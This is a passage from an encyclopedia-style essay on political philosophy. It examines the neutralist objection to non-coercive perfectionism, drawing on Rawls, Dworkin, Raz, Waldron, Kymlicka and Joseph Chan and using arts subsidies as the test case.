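# The neutralist objection to non-coercive perfectionism

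## What non-coercive perfectionism is and what neutralists say against it

In political philosophy, perfectionism is the view that the state may promote ways of life because they are good and discourage others because they are bad or worthless. Neutralism, also called anti-perfectionism, is the opposing view that the state may not act on judgments about which ways of life are better. Perfectionists have often been willing to use the criminal law. Many now prefer gentler means, such as subsidies, incentives, public provision, information and official praise, and some reject anything harsher. Non-coercive perfectionism uses only these gentler means and makes no option illegal. Neutralists answer that it still disrespects the citizens the state hopes to help.

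The name "perfectionism" misleads newcomers. In ordinary speech, a perfectionist is someone obsessed with doing things perfectly. In ethics, according to Lowry (2011) in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, it is someone who places great value on perfecting one's talents or character. Political perfectionists rarely if ever ask citizens to become perfect human beings, as Mang observes in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. The perfectionist policies he lists include support for museums, nature conservation and free access to reading material. Most people have encountered such policies without realizing that they reflect a philosophical doctrine.

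### A view of the good and a view of the state

Political perfectionism usually starts from a theory of what is good for people, and the two are easily confused. The theory, as Steven Wall presents it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), is that some activities, achievements and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. Friendship, for example, would be good even for a man who thought he could do without it. Some philosophers explain this by human nature (reasoning well is good for us because we are reasoning creatures), while others simply list the goods. The theory alone doesn't imply anything about what governments should do. A woman can believe that chess is a better pastime than slot machines, and tell her children so, while thinking the state should not be involved.

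Political perfectionism needs a premise beyond the theory, that the state may act on such judgments. Wall allows perfectionists a presumption in favour of this premise, because if good lives matter then, other things being equal, we should prefer institutions that promote them. The presumption can fail if the state is bad at promoting good lives. Perhaps an activity improves a life only if the person living it endorses its value, and official steering may not produce that endorsement. The presumption can also fail if the state has no right to promote good lives, however well it would do so. Neutralists mostly press this second point. The more sophisticated of them grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better than others and that officials have correctly identified the better ones, so proving that chess is more valuable than slot machines would not answer their objection.

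Perfectionists need not believe in a single best life. Joseph Raz, the best-known liberal perfectionist, thought that there were many good and incompatible ones. Wall has suggested that a perfectionist can consistently want the state to be neutral among ideals that reason cannot rank. But perfectionists reject neutrality towards worthless ideals.

"Neutral" can describe a policy's purpose, the reasoning behind it or its results. Under Patten's definitions in *Liberal Neutrality*, a state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful, and neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgment about the value of such a conception. Neutrality of effects would forbid policies that officials can expect to help some conceptions more than others, and neutralists mostly set that requirement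 aside. A rule against noise at night is harder on drummers than on chess players, but the state makes no judgment about the value of drumming if it adopts the rule because people need sleep.

Patten raises the hard case of a legislature that establishes a church to strengthen the state's authority, with no opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. The legislature's intentions count as neutral, though the policy plainly favours one religion. This is a real problem for the definitions of neutrality, but it has little bearing on the dispute over gentle perfectionism, where the state openly acts because it considers something good.

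Neutralists disagree about which political decisions the neutrality constraint covers. John Rawls is usually read as applying it only to constitutional matters and basic principles of justice, which would seem to exempt most museum budgets. Gerald Gaus applied it to every political decision, and for that reason Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, treats him as the more serious opponent.

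### The gentle instruments

A government that wants to favour a pursuit without outlawing its rivals has several tools:

- Subsidy: it pays part of a theatre's costs, so that seats are cheaper.
- Incentive: it lets people deduct the price of an evening class from their taxable income. A special tax on slot machines works the same way in reverse.
- Direct provision: it runs a free public library.
- Information: it publishes leaflets on what hard drugs do to the body.
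- Endorsement: it gives a poet a medal, and a minister makes a speech about her.

These measures look innocent compared with a ban. A ban threatens people with punishment and closes an option to those who wanted it, whereas a resident who never enters the library pays no fine and can spend the evening as he likes. Mang illustrates the difference with schooling. The state penalises people who stay away from compulsory education, but they may ignore voluntary education. Raz treated prison differently for a further reason. He cared about autonomy, which means being at least part author of one's own life, and prison takes away good options along with bad ones, which cheaper theatre seats do not. Official speech may look gentler still, and in *State Speech and Political Liberalism* the legal scholar Abner Greene argues that neutrality should restrain what the state regulates but leave it free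 to persuade.

Perfectionists also argue that government influence is inevitable. George Sher pointed out that whatever a government does will shape its citizens' preferences and incentives, making some pursuits easier and others more expensive. Since the influence is there anyway, he argued, a government takes away no further autonomy by exerting it on purpose. This is a good reply to people worried about the effects of such influence, but a weaker one to people who feel insulted by it, because they can resent a deliberate push that they would have shrugged off as an accident.

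Calling state support for theatres and libraries "non-coercive" is open to question, because governments fund it through compulsory taxation. Mang concedes that such measures are, strictly speaking, indirectly coercive. Billingham (2017) notes in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that Jonathan Quong still uses the usual label. Quong's *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) is the fullest statement of the neutralist case against these measures. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Wall avoids the problem of taxation by imagining an arts subsidy paid for by a voluntary state lottery. Anyone who still objects to the subsidy must object to something other than coercion, and neutralists have two such objections.

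### The two claims in the objection

One complaint, the poor-judge claim, is that gentle measures treat citizens as poor judges of their own good. Suppose everyone already has a fair share of money and knows how to get to the theatre. If officials still make the seats cheaper because they expect people left to themselves to choose something worse, they are acting on a low opinion of the people they govern. Jeremy Waldron, whom Wall quotes, wrote that deliberately changing someone's payoffs treats him as "incapable of making independent moral decisions". Quong classes most such policies as paternalism.

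The other complaint, the shared-grounds claim, is that these measures use common power for reasons that some citizens can reasonably reject. The state acts with everyone's money and in everyone's name, so each citizen may ask for a justification that she could accept. Rawls's test was whether citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse" the state's reasons. Citizens could make this complaint even if they all chose flawlessly, because it doesn't depend on how well people choose.

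Mang sets out the usual argument for the shared-grounds claim. People can reasonably disagree about the good life, and the state owes each citizen due respect when it justifies its use of power. The state therefore may not appeal to any conception of the good life in that justification, at least where constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake. Perfectionist policies always rely on such an appeal, so the state may not adopt them, at least in those cases.

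The objection depends mostly on the inference that a state which respects its citizens must stay silent about the good. Wall points out that a government might respect a citizen's rational powers by giving her its true reasons for a policy she dislikes, since she can think them over and change her mind. Respect requires neutrality only if the state must respect her present views as well as her capacity to revise them. Martha Nussbaum argues that it must, because people's doctrines are so deeply a part of their search for meaning that a government which publicly denigrates those doctrines marks the people who hold them as less worthy than other citizens. Her argument is persuasive for a religion or a way of life that is central to someone's identity. It is much less so for a mild preference for one hobby over another, and many non-coercive policies disfavour only preferences of that kind.

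### Reasonable disagreement

In the technical sense Rawls and Quong use, a reasonable citizen accepts that citizens are free and equal, seeks fair terms of cooperation and expects lasting disagreement about the good. Someone who wants other races to have fewer rights is not reasonable in this sense, and the state need not be neutral toward his outlook.

Rawls attributed lasting disagreement among reasonable citizens to what he called the burdens of judgment, the hazards of even careful and conscientious thinking. Mang lists six, all of which can arise in a single disagreement. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether a life of religious contemplation is better than one of public service. The evidence about how such lives turn out is complex and conflicting. The sisters agree that both inner peace and usefulness matter, but they weigh them differently. They both use the word "fulfilment",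 which has no precise boundaries. Their experience differs, since one went to a convent school and the other spent her twenties in a trade union. The considerations on each side are of different kinds, so they are hard to add up. And no life has room for everything worth cherishing, so each sister has to set priorities with little to guide her. They can disagree without either being stupid or selfish. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, an interview with Richard Marshall, Quong said that societies that protect basic rights and liberties will always have disagreement of this sort.

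Such disagreements often rest on what Rawls called comprehensive doctrines, which are systematic religious, moral or philosophical views of what matters in life as a whole. Catholicism is one, and so is a secular philosophy based on the view that the best life is an autonomous one. Quong told Marshall that a liberal state built on that ideal is in one way no different from a state that promotes Catholicism or Islam. The judgment that friendship makes a life better is not a comprehensive doctrine, since people of many faiths and none can agree on it. The philosopher Joseph Chan bases his moderate perfectionism on piecemeal judgments like this one.

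The more easily a view counts as reasonable, the more the shared-grounds claim forbids. If a view is reasonable only when its adherents would still hold it after new information and critical reflection, many popular outlooks will fail, and the state may favour better-supported ones over them. If any sincere effort to find meaning in life is enough, the state must stay neutral among nearly all outlooks, including astrology. Wall argues that it is then hard to say that neutrality honours people's capacity to respond to reasons, which was supposed to be its purpose. People also disagree reasonably about justice, which raises a further difficulty. Political liberals, following Rawls and Charles Larmore, hold that political power needs a justification free of any contested account of the good life, yet they let the state enforce contested views of justice. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again*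 addresses the charge that this difference in treatment is arbitrary.

### Why a perfectionist has to answer both

A policy can be objectionable on the poor-judge claim alone. Suppose a town gives a cinema voucher to every adult who attends a dental check-up. Everyone in the town, whatever their religion or philosophy, agrees that healthy teeth are well worth a half-hour visit. The town therefore isn't taking sides on a disputed ideal, and most defenders of neutrality allow the state to promote goods that everyone accepts. Residents pay for their own fillings, so the town saves no money by offering the voucher. It does so because it has a low opinion of residents' ability to act on what they value, and expects them to keep putting off the visit to their own detriment.

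That example relies partly on the agreement about the half hour. Gaus held that a shared value is not enough to justify a policy. He argued that we may all value health and still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage, so not everyone has a conclusive reason to accept measures against it. By his standard, very few real health campaigns would escape the shared-grounds claim.

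Suppose a government spends tax money to preserve a prehistoric painting in a sealed cave that no visitor will ever enter, because it thinks such a thing ought to go on existing. The poor-judge claim does not apply, because the government is not trying to improve anybody's life and needs no opinion about how well anybody chooses. Wall makes the same point about officials who fund art and science because excellence matters in itself. But a taxpayer who is paying for the painting can reasonably hold that it has no value if nobody sees it, so the shared-grounds claim applies on its own.

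So the instrument alone does not settle whether a policy is open to the poor-judge claim. A government may make the same cut to the price of arts tickets either to steer the public towards more sophisticated pastimes or to give artists audiences and a livelihood. *Arts, Excellence, and Warranted Self-Respect* defends the subsidy on the artists' behalf and condemns the steering as the work of a busybody.

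Suppose a city taxes each of its 100,000 residents 10 and spends the resulting 1,000,000 on cutting the price of 50,000 concert tickets from 40 to 20. It subsidizes the tickets because it thinks concerts enrich people's lives. It doesn't ban other entertainment or require anyone to attend.

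## 1971 to 1989: arts subsidies become the test case

Few American liberals in the 1960s would have been troubled by a city making concerts cheaper because they enrich people's lives. The National Endowment for the Arts, the federal agency that gives grants to artists and arts organisations, dates from 1965. According to ArtsJournal's *Liberal arts* (2026), it grew out of a liberal consensus that a little perfectionism was compatible with liberal principles. John Rawls broke with that consensus. Under the theory of justice he published in 1971, the city could not tax its residents to cut ticket prices on the ground that concerts are excellent, even if they are. Subsidies for opera and theatre then became philosophers' standard example of a gentle perfectionist policy. Such subsidies send nobody to prison, though many of the people who fund them never attend the performances.

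### Paying for excellence by consent

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or beliefs about what makes a life worth living. He called this hypothetical situation the original position. He argued that people in this position would first choose equal basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity and a rule allowing economic inequalities only when they benefit the worst off. He also considered whether they would accept a principle of perfection, which directs society to promote human excellence in art, science and culture.

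The strict version of perfectionism has only one principle, which is to maximise excellence. Rawls cited Nietzsche, who at times wrote that mankind should live for the sake of great individuals such as Socrates and Goethe. A woman in the original position might turn out to be a devout member of a religion that contributes nothing by the official standard of excellence. Since she cannot rule this out, accepting the standard would gamble with her freedom, and equal liberty for everyone is the safer choice. The strict version also gives weak support to equal rights. If gifted people keep producing more as they receive more, a society could maximise excellence by giving a few of them far greater opportunities.

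Nearly everyone who favours arts subsidies holds a moderate view rather than the strict version, treating excellence as one consideration among several. Rawls admitted that such views are "not easy to argue against". He replied that people in the original position would still have no shared standard of excellence to agree on, and that standards which work well within an artistic tradition become "unsettled and idiosyncratic" when officials apply them to public questions. He also suspected that people appeal to excellence when their other arguments have failed. For example, those who want to prohibit certain sexual relationships often call them degrading because they cannot show that the relationships violate anyone's rights. That is a good reason to distrust perfectionist bans, but it counts for less against an opera subsidy, whose supporters usually say from the start that they value opera.

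Rawls thought one person's work was often plainly superior to another's, and wrote that "comparisons of intrinsic value can obviously be made." But he wanted people who love opera to pursue it as believers pursue a religion, by forming associations, charging for what they offer and asking for donations. In his view, the state may not subsidise opera, theatre or even universities for their intrinsic value at significant expense to people who get nothing in return. It may fund them if doing so helps to secure equal liberty or serves the long-term interests of the least advantaged, as music lessons in poor schools might.

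Rawls did leave the public one way to pay for opera simply because it thinks opera excellent. He proposed a separate representative body, the exchange branch, for public spending that justice does not require. It would follow a rule that the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896. Representatives vote on each project together with a plan for dividing its cost, and the project goes ahead only if they agree unanimously or nearly so. Wicksell reasoned that if a project is worth more than it costs, some division of the cost will leave everybody better off, and that if nobody can find such a division, the project is a waste of money.

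Suppose a city wants to restore the façade of its old opera house for 1,000,000. Of its 100,000 residents, 40,000 would each find the restoration worth 25, and the other 60,000 would each find it worth 5. The total value is 1,300,000, so the project is worth doing. A flat tax of 10 would fail, because most residents would pay 10 for something worth 5 to them. But a tax of 19 on each admirer and 4 on everyone else raises exactly 1,000,000 and leaves every resident better off. Admirers may vote for it because they consider the building a masterpiece. Rawls had no objection, since the state uses its power only to stop each resident from waiting for the others to pay.

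The exchange branch is much less helpful with concert tickets. Residents who never attend will refuse to pay any share of the subsidy. Suppose 25,000 concertgoers cover the whole 1,000,000, at 40 each, and each buys two tickets. Each saves 20 per ticket, or 40 altogether, which is what the tax cost them, so they are no better off than if they had paid full price. The scheme is useful mainly for public goods, meaning goods from which people cannot be excluded and which one person's use does not reduce for others. The view of a façade meets both conditions, unlike a seat in a concert hall.

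The scheme has problems even for public goods. Rawls conceded that people would conceal their preferences, and an admirer who pretends to value the façade at only 5 saves 15. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, adds that if only willing residents pay, the rest enjoy the result for free, while charging them at the gate may defeat the purpose of a public park or museum. Rawls also said that nobody would pay these taxes without consenting. That isn't quite true if near-unanimity is enough, since a vote of 99,000 to 1,000 would tax a thousand people against their will. The scheme also presupposes a just distribution of income. Without one, a poor resident's low bid may reflect her rent more than her opinion of the architecture.

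Hume notes that by 2001 Rawls had become more sympathetic to perfectionist defences of arts funding. Well before then, another leading neutralist had tried to justify arts subsidies without appealing to perfection.

### Culture as an inheritance

Ronald Dworkin presented "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" at the Metropolitan Museum in New York and included it in his 1985 collection *A Matter of Principle*. He began with two ways of thinking about arts funding and found both inadequate.

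On the economic approach, a community should have whatever art its members are willing to pay for. Rushton (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Public Funding for the Arts*, calls the assumption behind it consumer sovereignty, which holds that individuals are the best judges of their own well-being and that their tastes are not open to dispute. The market will usually provide the art they want, so a subsidy needs evidence that the market has failed. For instance, a large museum may attract tourists whose spending benefits New Yorkers who never visit it. Dworkin and other neutralists have allowed that this benefit could justify some funding, but it does not justify funding a small theatre that plays to forty people.

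Dworkin therefore considered a more ambitious economic argument. Popular entertainment borrows plots, tunes and techniques from art that few people buy, so television viewers may benefit from experimental plays they would never watch, and perhaps they should help pay for them. But nobody can work out how much they should pay. The benefits may take decades to arrive and will go to people whose tastes depend partly on what we fund now. We can't ask those people what they would pay, or even describe their preferences without assuming an answer to the funding question. Dworkin concluded that the economic approach could neither justify such subsidies nor rule them out.

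On the lofty approach, people need excellent art to flourish, whether or not they want it, and the state must provide it if they will not buy it. To liberals this looks paternalistic and elitist. In a sentence that Hume and many others quote, Dworkin gave the liberal view that no government should justify its spending by assuming that "some ways of leading one's life are more worthy than others". His example was looking at a Titian instead of watching football on television. Even if looking at the Titian is more worthwhile, on this view the government may not use everyone's taxes to act on that opinion.

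Dworkin's alternative rests on a distinction between two things a culture provides: particular works, such as novels and symphonies, and a structure of shared language, forms and conventions without which nobody could value those works. A reader can enjoy a parody of a detective story only because detective stories exist and she knows how they go. If a generation let fiction die out altogether, its grandchildren would have no supply of novels and would not know what it was to want one.

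The structure of a culture can be rich or poor, much as a language can. Dworkin called a rich structure one that "multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value". He argued that we inherited our culture's structure and that justice requires us to leave it at least as rich as we found it. The state may therefore spend money on the arts as a trustee for later generations. It should aim for diversity and innovation in the culture as a whole, without trying to pick the best works. He generally preferred indirect help, such as tax exemptions for donations, because officials then don't have to choose between theatre companies.

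Bernard Williams welcomed the inclusion of Dworkin's essay when he reviewed *A Matter of Principle* in the *London Review of Books*. According to Williams, Dworkin concluded that a liberal state can support the arts without paternalism or elitism as long as it does not treat one kind of art as more excellent than another. It is less certain that Dworkin met this condition himself.

He did avoid the poor-judge claim. A trustee can preserve art forms for our grandchildren without having a low opinion of their judgment, because however wise they are, they cannot choose an art form that died out before they were born.

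Dworkin's argument is weaker against the shared-grounds claim. He needed the premise that people are better off with complex and varied possibilities. A father in a strict religious community, who has watched half the young people leave for the city, may deny this because he thinks a good life needs a few clear duties and not too many distractions. A defender of Dworkin can answer that a rich culture has room for simple lives too. That is true for many individuals, but it doesn't help a community that can survive only if its members have few alternatives. Dworkin ranks environments rather than the lives people lead in them, but people who disagree about lives will often disagree about environments too.

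Officials who want to enrich the structure must decide what counts as enriching it. Suppose they have enough money to save either the last school of harpsichord making or the last workshop that repairs mechanical slot machines. Each keeps a distinct possibility alive. If the officials favor the school because harpsichords matter more, they are judging which possibilities have value, and Dworkin seems to encourage this with his phrase "opportunities of value". If they refuse to make that judgment, the workshop has as strong a claim on the budget as the school. Ishikawa, writing in Japanese about Dworkin's two approaches, argues that neutrality and the protection of cultural diversity are not always compatible, and that in practice someone has to ask from whose point of view a policy is neutral.

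Harry Brighouse raised a different doubt in 1995. He argued that even if arts funding has a neutral purpose, citizens must be able to see that it does, because they have an interest in understanding their government's decisions. Arts grants make this difficult because the money always goes to particular works. One year a religious exhibition may get a grant and a queer theatre company may not, and the next year it may be the other way round. A disappointed citizen will suspect favouritism, and a theory about the structure of culture is unlikely to reassure him. Brighouse thought defence and health care escaped this suspicion because justice requires governments to provide them, whereas he considered arts funding discretionary.

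He was not persuaded even by the case for an arts programme in a poor inner city, because such a programme favours the residents who happen to like the arts. He argued that justice instead requires redistributing wealth, which residents can then use as they see fit.

Hume, who defends arts funding on the neutral ground that it helps citizens understand one another, thinks Brighouse draws too rigid a line between discretionary and required spending. This seems right, since a health service has to choose between paying for fertility treatment and hip replacements, and its patients may suspect it of favouritism too. Brighouse's doubt is also more serious for a committee that awards grants than for the tax exemptions Dworkin preferred. But governments can try so hard to avoid appearing to judge art that they have trouble explaining what the money is for. ArtsJournal complains that American policymakers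 no longer dare to make claims about excellence and talk about quantity instead, as if "more art" were an aim that required no judgment. Its main example is the guaranteed income for artists, which pays them to do whatever they like.

### Autonomy and good options

Joseph Raz saw no need to find neutral reasons for supporting worthwhile pursuits. His book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) joined liberalism to perfectionism, its traditional opponent, as Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*. Raz based the combination on autonomy, a value liberals already cared about.

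Raz thought that a person could be part author of her own life only under three conditions. First, she needs mental abilities such as forming intentions and planning how to carry them out. Second, she needs an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only things like when to eat and sleep. He also imagined a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. However resourceful and brave she is, all her choices are about staying alive. Neither can shape much of a life from such trivial or desperate choices. Third, she needs independence, meaning that other people don't control her choices through coercion or manipulation.

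Raz added that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue what is good. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz*, by the philosopher Robert George, treats this as a main difference between Raz and orthodox liberals. We don't think a murder is better because the murderer chose it freely, for example. If anything, we think worse of him for it. Raz inferred that people need plenty of good options to be autonomous, but that the state has no reason to preserve bad ones for the sake of autonomy.

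Steven Wall, a perfectionist and former student of Raz's, disagrees with part of this. In *Autonomy and options*, he argues that for some people a range of options may be inadequate unless it includes some immoral ones. He may have in mind someone who values his own honesty more because he could have cheated. If Wall is right, even a perfectionist state should hesitate before trying to eliminate every bad option.

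Raz argued that if autonomy matters and people cannot have it without good options, then we owe it to one another to help provide those options. Individuals can't do this alone. No one can become an architect in a society without clients, building firms or an idea of what architects do, and no one can create these conditions just by deciding to. Governments therefore act on everyone's behalf when they tax citizens and use the money to support valuable pursuits.

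As Billingham explains, Raz also held that people who fail in this duty harm those whose options they should have helped to provide. Raz accepted the harm principle, under which the state may coerce people only to prevent harm, so this view allowed him to defend compulsory taxes for the theatre while opposing a ban on worthless entertainment.

Raz's examples of gentle support include honours for artists, grants to people who set up community centres, and a heavier tax on hunting than on other leisure activities. He rejected harsher measures partly because prison restricts people's options. He also thought that coercion subjects one person's will to another's, which violates the condition of independence and expresses disrespect. He thought the same of manipulation, so perfectionists had to show that subsidies do not manipulate. Quong built an argument on this point in 2011.

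Raz's duty to provide options is also too general to settle which arts a government should fund. A post on a King's College London blog quotes him on the government's obligation to provide an adequate range and observes that citizens of a pluralist society will never agree about what that range should include. Raz could accept this. He did not think that anyone's autonomy depended on opera, since a person with a good job, close friends and a choir to sing in can be the author of her life without it. But then the duty does not require a government to fund opera instead of folk dancing. Officials who choose opera have to give another reason, and citizens who find that reason unconvincing still pay for the opera.

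### Prices, merits and civil society

Jeremy Waldron's 1989 article on *The Morality of Freedom* attacked the idea that taxes and subsidies are harmless alternatives to bans. He argued that a decision about how to live should depend on the merits of the options, and that when the government changes their prices to influence the decision, it makes the decision depend on something else.

The city's concert subsidy shows what he meant. Suppose a resident values a concert at 35 and a film at 22. A concert ticket costs 40 and a cinema ticket 10, so he goes to the cinema, which leaves him 12 ahead, where the concert would leave him 5 behind. If the city cuts the price of concerts to 20, the concert leaves him 15 ahead, so he goes to that instead. His opinion of music and films hasn't changed. The officials, who believe concerts are better, have got him to attend one without giving him any reason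 to agree with them. Raz's tax on hunting works the same way in reverse, because a hunter who gives up when he can no longer afford it has not concluded that anything was wrong with hunting.

Some of this is hard to deny. If officials hope that people will come to appreciate music, a full hall is poor evidence that they have. Yet a perfectionist can reply that people never chose on the merits alone. The original price of 40 reflects the musicians' wages and the rent of the hall, not the quality of the concert, so the resident who stayed away because of that price was not judging the music either. Waldron's supporters may answer that an unsubsidised price at least reflects what the resident's choice costs other people, and that nobody set it to steer him. The perfectionist's reply therefore weakens the claim that subsidies distort a choice made purely on the merits, but it does not answer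 the complaint about deliberate steering.

Raz's theory suggests a more ambitious reply. Billingham makes it in answering Quong, and it applies equally well to Waldron. Waldron compares the subsidised choice with one in which residents keep their money and spend it as they like. But if residents owe one another an adequate range of options, they were not entitled to keep all of that money. When the city taxes them to fund the orchestra, it corrects their failure to meet that duty rather than interfering with a situation that was already fair.

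This reply is good when the subsidy creates or saves an option. If the orchestra would disband without public money, the subsidy gives the resident a choice he would otherwise lack, and he can then consider it on its merits. The reply is less convincing if the orchestra would have kept selling tickets at 40 anyway. It doesn't justify a tax on hunting, which adds no options. To defend that tax, Raz has to claim that hunting is bad and that having fewer hunters reduces no one's autonomy, a judgment Waldron wants the state to leave to the hunter.

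Other perfectionists point to the inequality of existing societies. Mang's *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism* (2015) responds to neutralists who think that perfectionist policies would be unnecessary once everyone had a fair share of resources. He argues that existing societies are far from achieving fair shares. If a cleaner cannot afford a concert ticket, cutting the price lets the concert's merits affect her decision for the first time. Brighouse would give her the money instead. Mang insists that the policies matter for the good life as well as for reducing unfairness, but Waldron would have to concede only the point about unfairness.

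Will Kymlicka's article *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) answers communitarian critics who thought that neutral states were biased towards individualistic ways of life, because such states ignored how much people depend on society to discover what is good. Kymlicka agreed that people learn what is worth doing from families, friends, churches, clubs and universities, and by arguing with one another, but he did not think this required the state to judge what is good. He saw the choice as one between perfectionism in society and perfectionism in government, and thought a neutral state could welcome the first while rejecting the second.

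He also thought that government was a bad place to evaluate ways of life. If public support depends on an official judgment, people must defend their pursuits in terms that officials and majorities understand, which favours the articulate and well connected. A small immigrant community may cherish a form of worship or storytelling that its members can't easily explain to outsiders and may not want to. In civil society they can carry on with it whether or not others take an interest. Once grants are at stake, they have to make a case for it or lose out to groups with better advocates.

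Raz's book contains the beginnings of a reply. He wrote that perfectionist ideals require public action to survive, and that without it many cherished parts of our culture would be in danger. A valuable practice may disappear without anyone in civil society having judged it worthless, since its admirers may be scattered or poor, or each may expect the others to keep it going. Wall similarly writes that an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, in tension with the market's tendency to destroy old ways of doing things and replace them with new ones. For example, a man who has spent thirty years mastering a craft can lose the options he built his life around because customers preferred something cheaper.

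Kymlicka's answer to this was that the state could make sure there were enough options by offering tax credits to people who gave money to cultural causes. Citizens would then support whatever they thought valuable, and officials would not decide which practices deserved to survive. This is close to Dworkin's preference for tax exemptions. The storytellers would not have to apply to the grants committee, but they would still need donors, and rich citizens would have more influence over the culture than poor ones unless the state equalised the credits. The tax office would also need a list of causes that qualified as cultural, so some official would have to decide whether the slot-machine workshop belonged on it.

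## 1993 to 2003: public justification and Joseph Chan's moderate perfectionism

Any decision about which causes qualify for public support will disappoint some taxpayers, who may ask what entitles the government to act on such decisions at all. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls proposed a general test for such complaints. Many neutralists concluded that support for worthwhile pursuits would fail it. Joseph Chan, a political philosopher in Hong Kong, argued that they had shown this only for an extreme form of perfectionism.

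### The principle of legitimacy

Rawls thought that in a democracy political power is the coercive power of free and equal citizens acting as a body, so a majority that uses it is using power that also belongs to the minority. His principle of legitimacy therefore holds that citizens exercise this power properly only under a constitution whose essentials they can reasonably expect everyone to endorse, in the light of "principles and ideals acceptable to their common human reason".

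Popularity is not enough to meet the "reasonably expect" standard, though the standard does not require consulting every citizen. If 95 percent of a country's people belong to one church, they still cannot reasonably expect the other 5 percent, as free and equal citizens, to endorse a constitution that rests on the church's teaching.

In 1993 Rawls made a new case against perfectionism. His 1971 argument had relied on the original position, but he now began from the lasting disagreement among citizens of a free society. He treated perfectionist views as comprehensive doctrines, which in his view cannot be the shared basis of political power. De Araujo, Mauricio Junior and colleagues (2024), in *A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan*, call these two arguments the first and second generations of his reasons.

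The principle probably does not cover an ordinary arts budget. It applies to constitutional essentials, meaning the structure of government and basic rights such as the vote and freedom of conscience. Rawls wanted citizens to use shared reasons for questions of basic justice too, such as whether everyone has a fair opportunity to compete for jobs. But he said that many political questions, such as funding for museums and the arts, usually fall outside both groups. On this reading, a council that wins fair elections and respects everyone's rights may approve a concert subsidy by majority vote because most councillors think music enriches people's lives. Rawls thought it usually better to argue from shared political values even then, but he did not insist on it.

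Whether this limit is defensible depends on what the principle is for. If it protects people's basic standing as citizens, the limit makes sense, because a resident who loses the vote on concerts is 10 poorer but can still vote, worship and speak freely. If citizens owe one another shared reasons because political power is coercive, the limit looks arbitrary, since the tax office will pursue her for the 10 as it would for any other debt. Small measures can also add up. One concert subsidy doesn't make anyone a second-class citizen, but a government that spent its entire budget for culture, schools and broadcasting on a single outlook might make some people second-class citizens without changing the constitution.

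### From disagreement to neutrality

In numbered steps, Mang's version of the argument from reasonable disagreement to neutrality runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people can disagree about the good life.
2. When the state justifies its use of political power, it must give due respect to each citizen.
3. Therefore, the state may not appeal to any conception of the good life when it justifies its use of political power (from 1 and 2).
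4. Perfectionist policies always involve an appeal to some conception of the good life.
5. Therefore, the state may not adopt perfectionist policies (from 3 and 4).

Those who accept Rawls's limit add "at least where constitutional essentials or basic justice are at stake" to steps 3 and 5. With that addition, the argument does not rule out the concert subsidy, so neutralists who want to rule it out need the version without the limit.

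Even if respect requires shared reasons, step 3 does not follow from the earlier steps. Doctors disagree about much of medicine, but they agree that smoking causes cancer, and their other disagreements don't require a health ministry to stay silent about it. To reach step 3, a neutralist has to show that reasonable people disagree about every conception of the good life, which is a much stronger claim than step 1.

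The plausibility of the stronger claim depends on what counts as a conception of the good life. Mang defines one as a more or less systematic view of which things make a life good and how they bear on a person's well-being and character. Reasonable people do seem to disagree about all views of that kind. But on this definition step 4 is false, since a councillor who votes for cheaper concerts because music enriches people's lives doesn't need a systematic view. If we broaden the term to cover her opinion about music, step 4 becomes true, but it is no longer obvious that reasonable people disagree about every conception of the good life.

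### Four kinds of judgment

Chan (2000), in *Legitimacy, unanimity, and perfectionism*, focused on this ambiguity. He thought perfectionism was the natural starting point. If people care about living well, why shouldn't the state help them? As de Araujo and colleagues explain, he complained that neutralists wanted to keep conceptions of the good life out of politics but often failed to say what such a conception was. He thought their case was plausible only for conceptions that resemble religious doctrines, which typically cover all of life, exclude their rivals and require full commitment.

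Chan replaced the single term with three. Agency goods are virtues or dispositions that are part of a good life, such as practical reason, courage and sincerity. Prudential goods are things that contribute to a good life, such as aesthetic experience, human relationships and knowledge. A way of life is a person's whole pattern of living, which "embodies a particular ranking" of these goods and a particular way of realizing them. A nun and a surgeon may both value knowledge, friendship and courage but have very different ways of life because they rank and pursue these goods differently.

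With these terms, he separated four kinds of judgment that people make about the good life:

- Specific judgments about agency goods, for example that courage makes a life better.
- Specific judgments about prudential goods, for example that listening to music does.
- Local comparative judgments about particular ways of life. Chan compared an intelligent, upright person with a gift for music and philosophy, a good family and good friends with a drug addict who sacrifices every other good to his addiction. He thought no reasonable person would deny that the first way of life was more worthwhile.
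- Comprehensive doctrines, which rank goods and ways of life across the board.

Extreme perfectionism bases state policy on a comprehensive doctrine, while moderate perfectionism relies only on the other three kinds of judgment. Chan agreed with neutralists that the state should not promote comprehensive doctrines, because it should not base policy on beliefs that nobody can rationally defend or that most people find highly counterintuitive. But he thought this objection did not apply to the more modest judgments. In a footnote he wrote that Rawls's arguments exclude only the extreme version, "leaving intact a more plausible version that I outline."

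An extreme perfectionist in Chan's sense may be far gentler than the strict perfectionist Rawls associated with Nietzsche, who would sacrifice equal liberty to excellence. De Araujo and colleagues equate the two views and say that no liberal defends extreme perfectionism. But Chan's label depends on where a perfectionist gets his premises. Mang counts Raz as a comprehensive perfectionist because Raz's politics rests on a doctrine of autonomy, yet Raz wanted only honours, grants and taxes. Chan's distinction can therefore apply even between two patrons of the same theatre, one who funds it because it serves an ideal of autonomous living and one who funds it because people of many outlooks agree that drama is worth having.

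### What makes moderate perfectionism moderate

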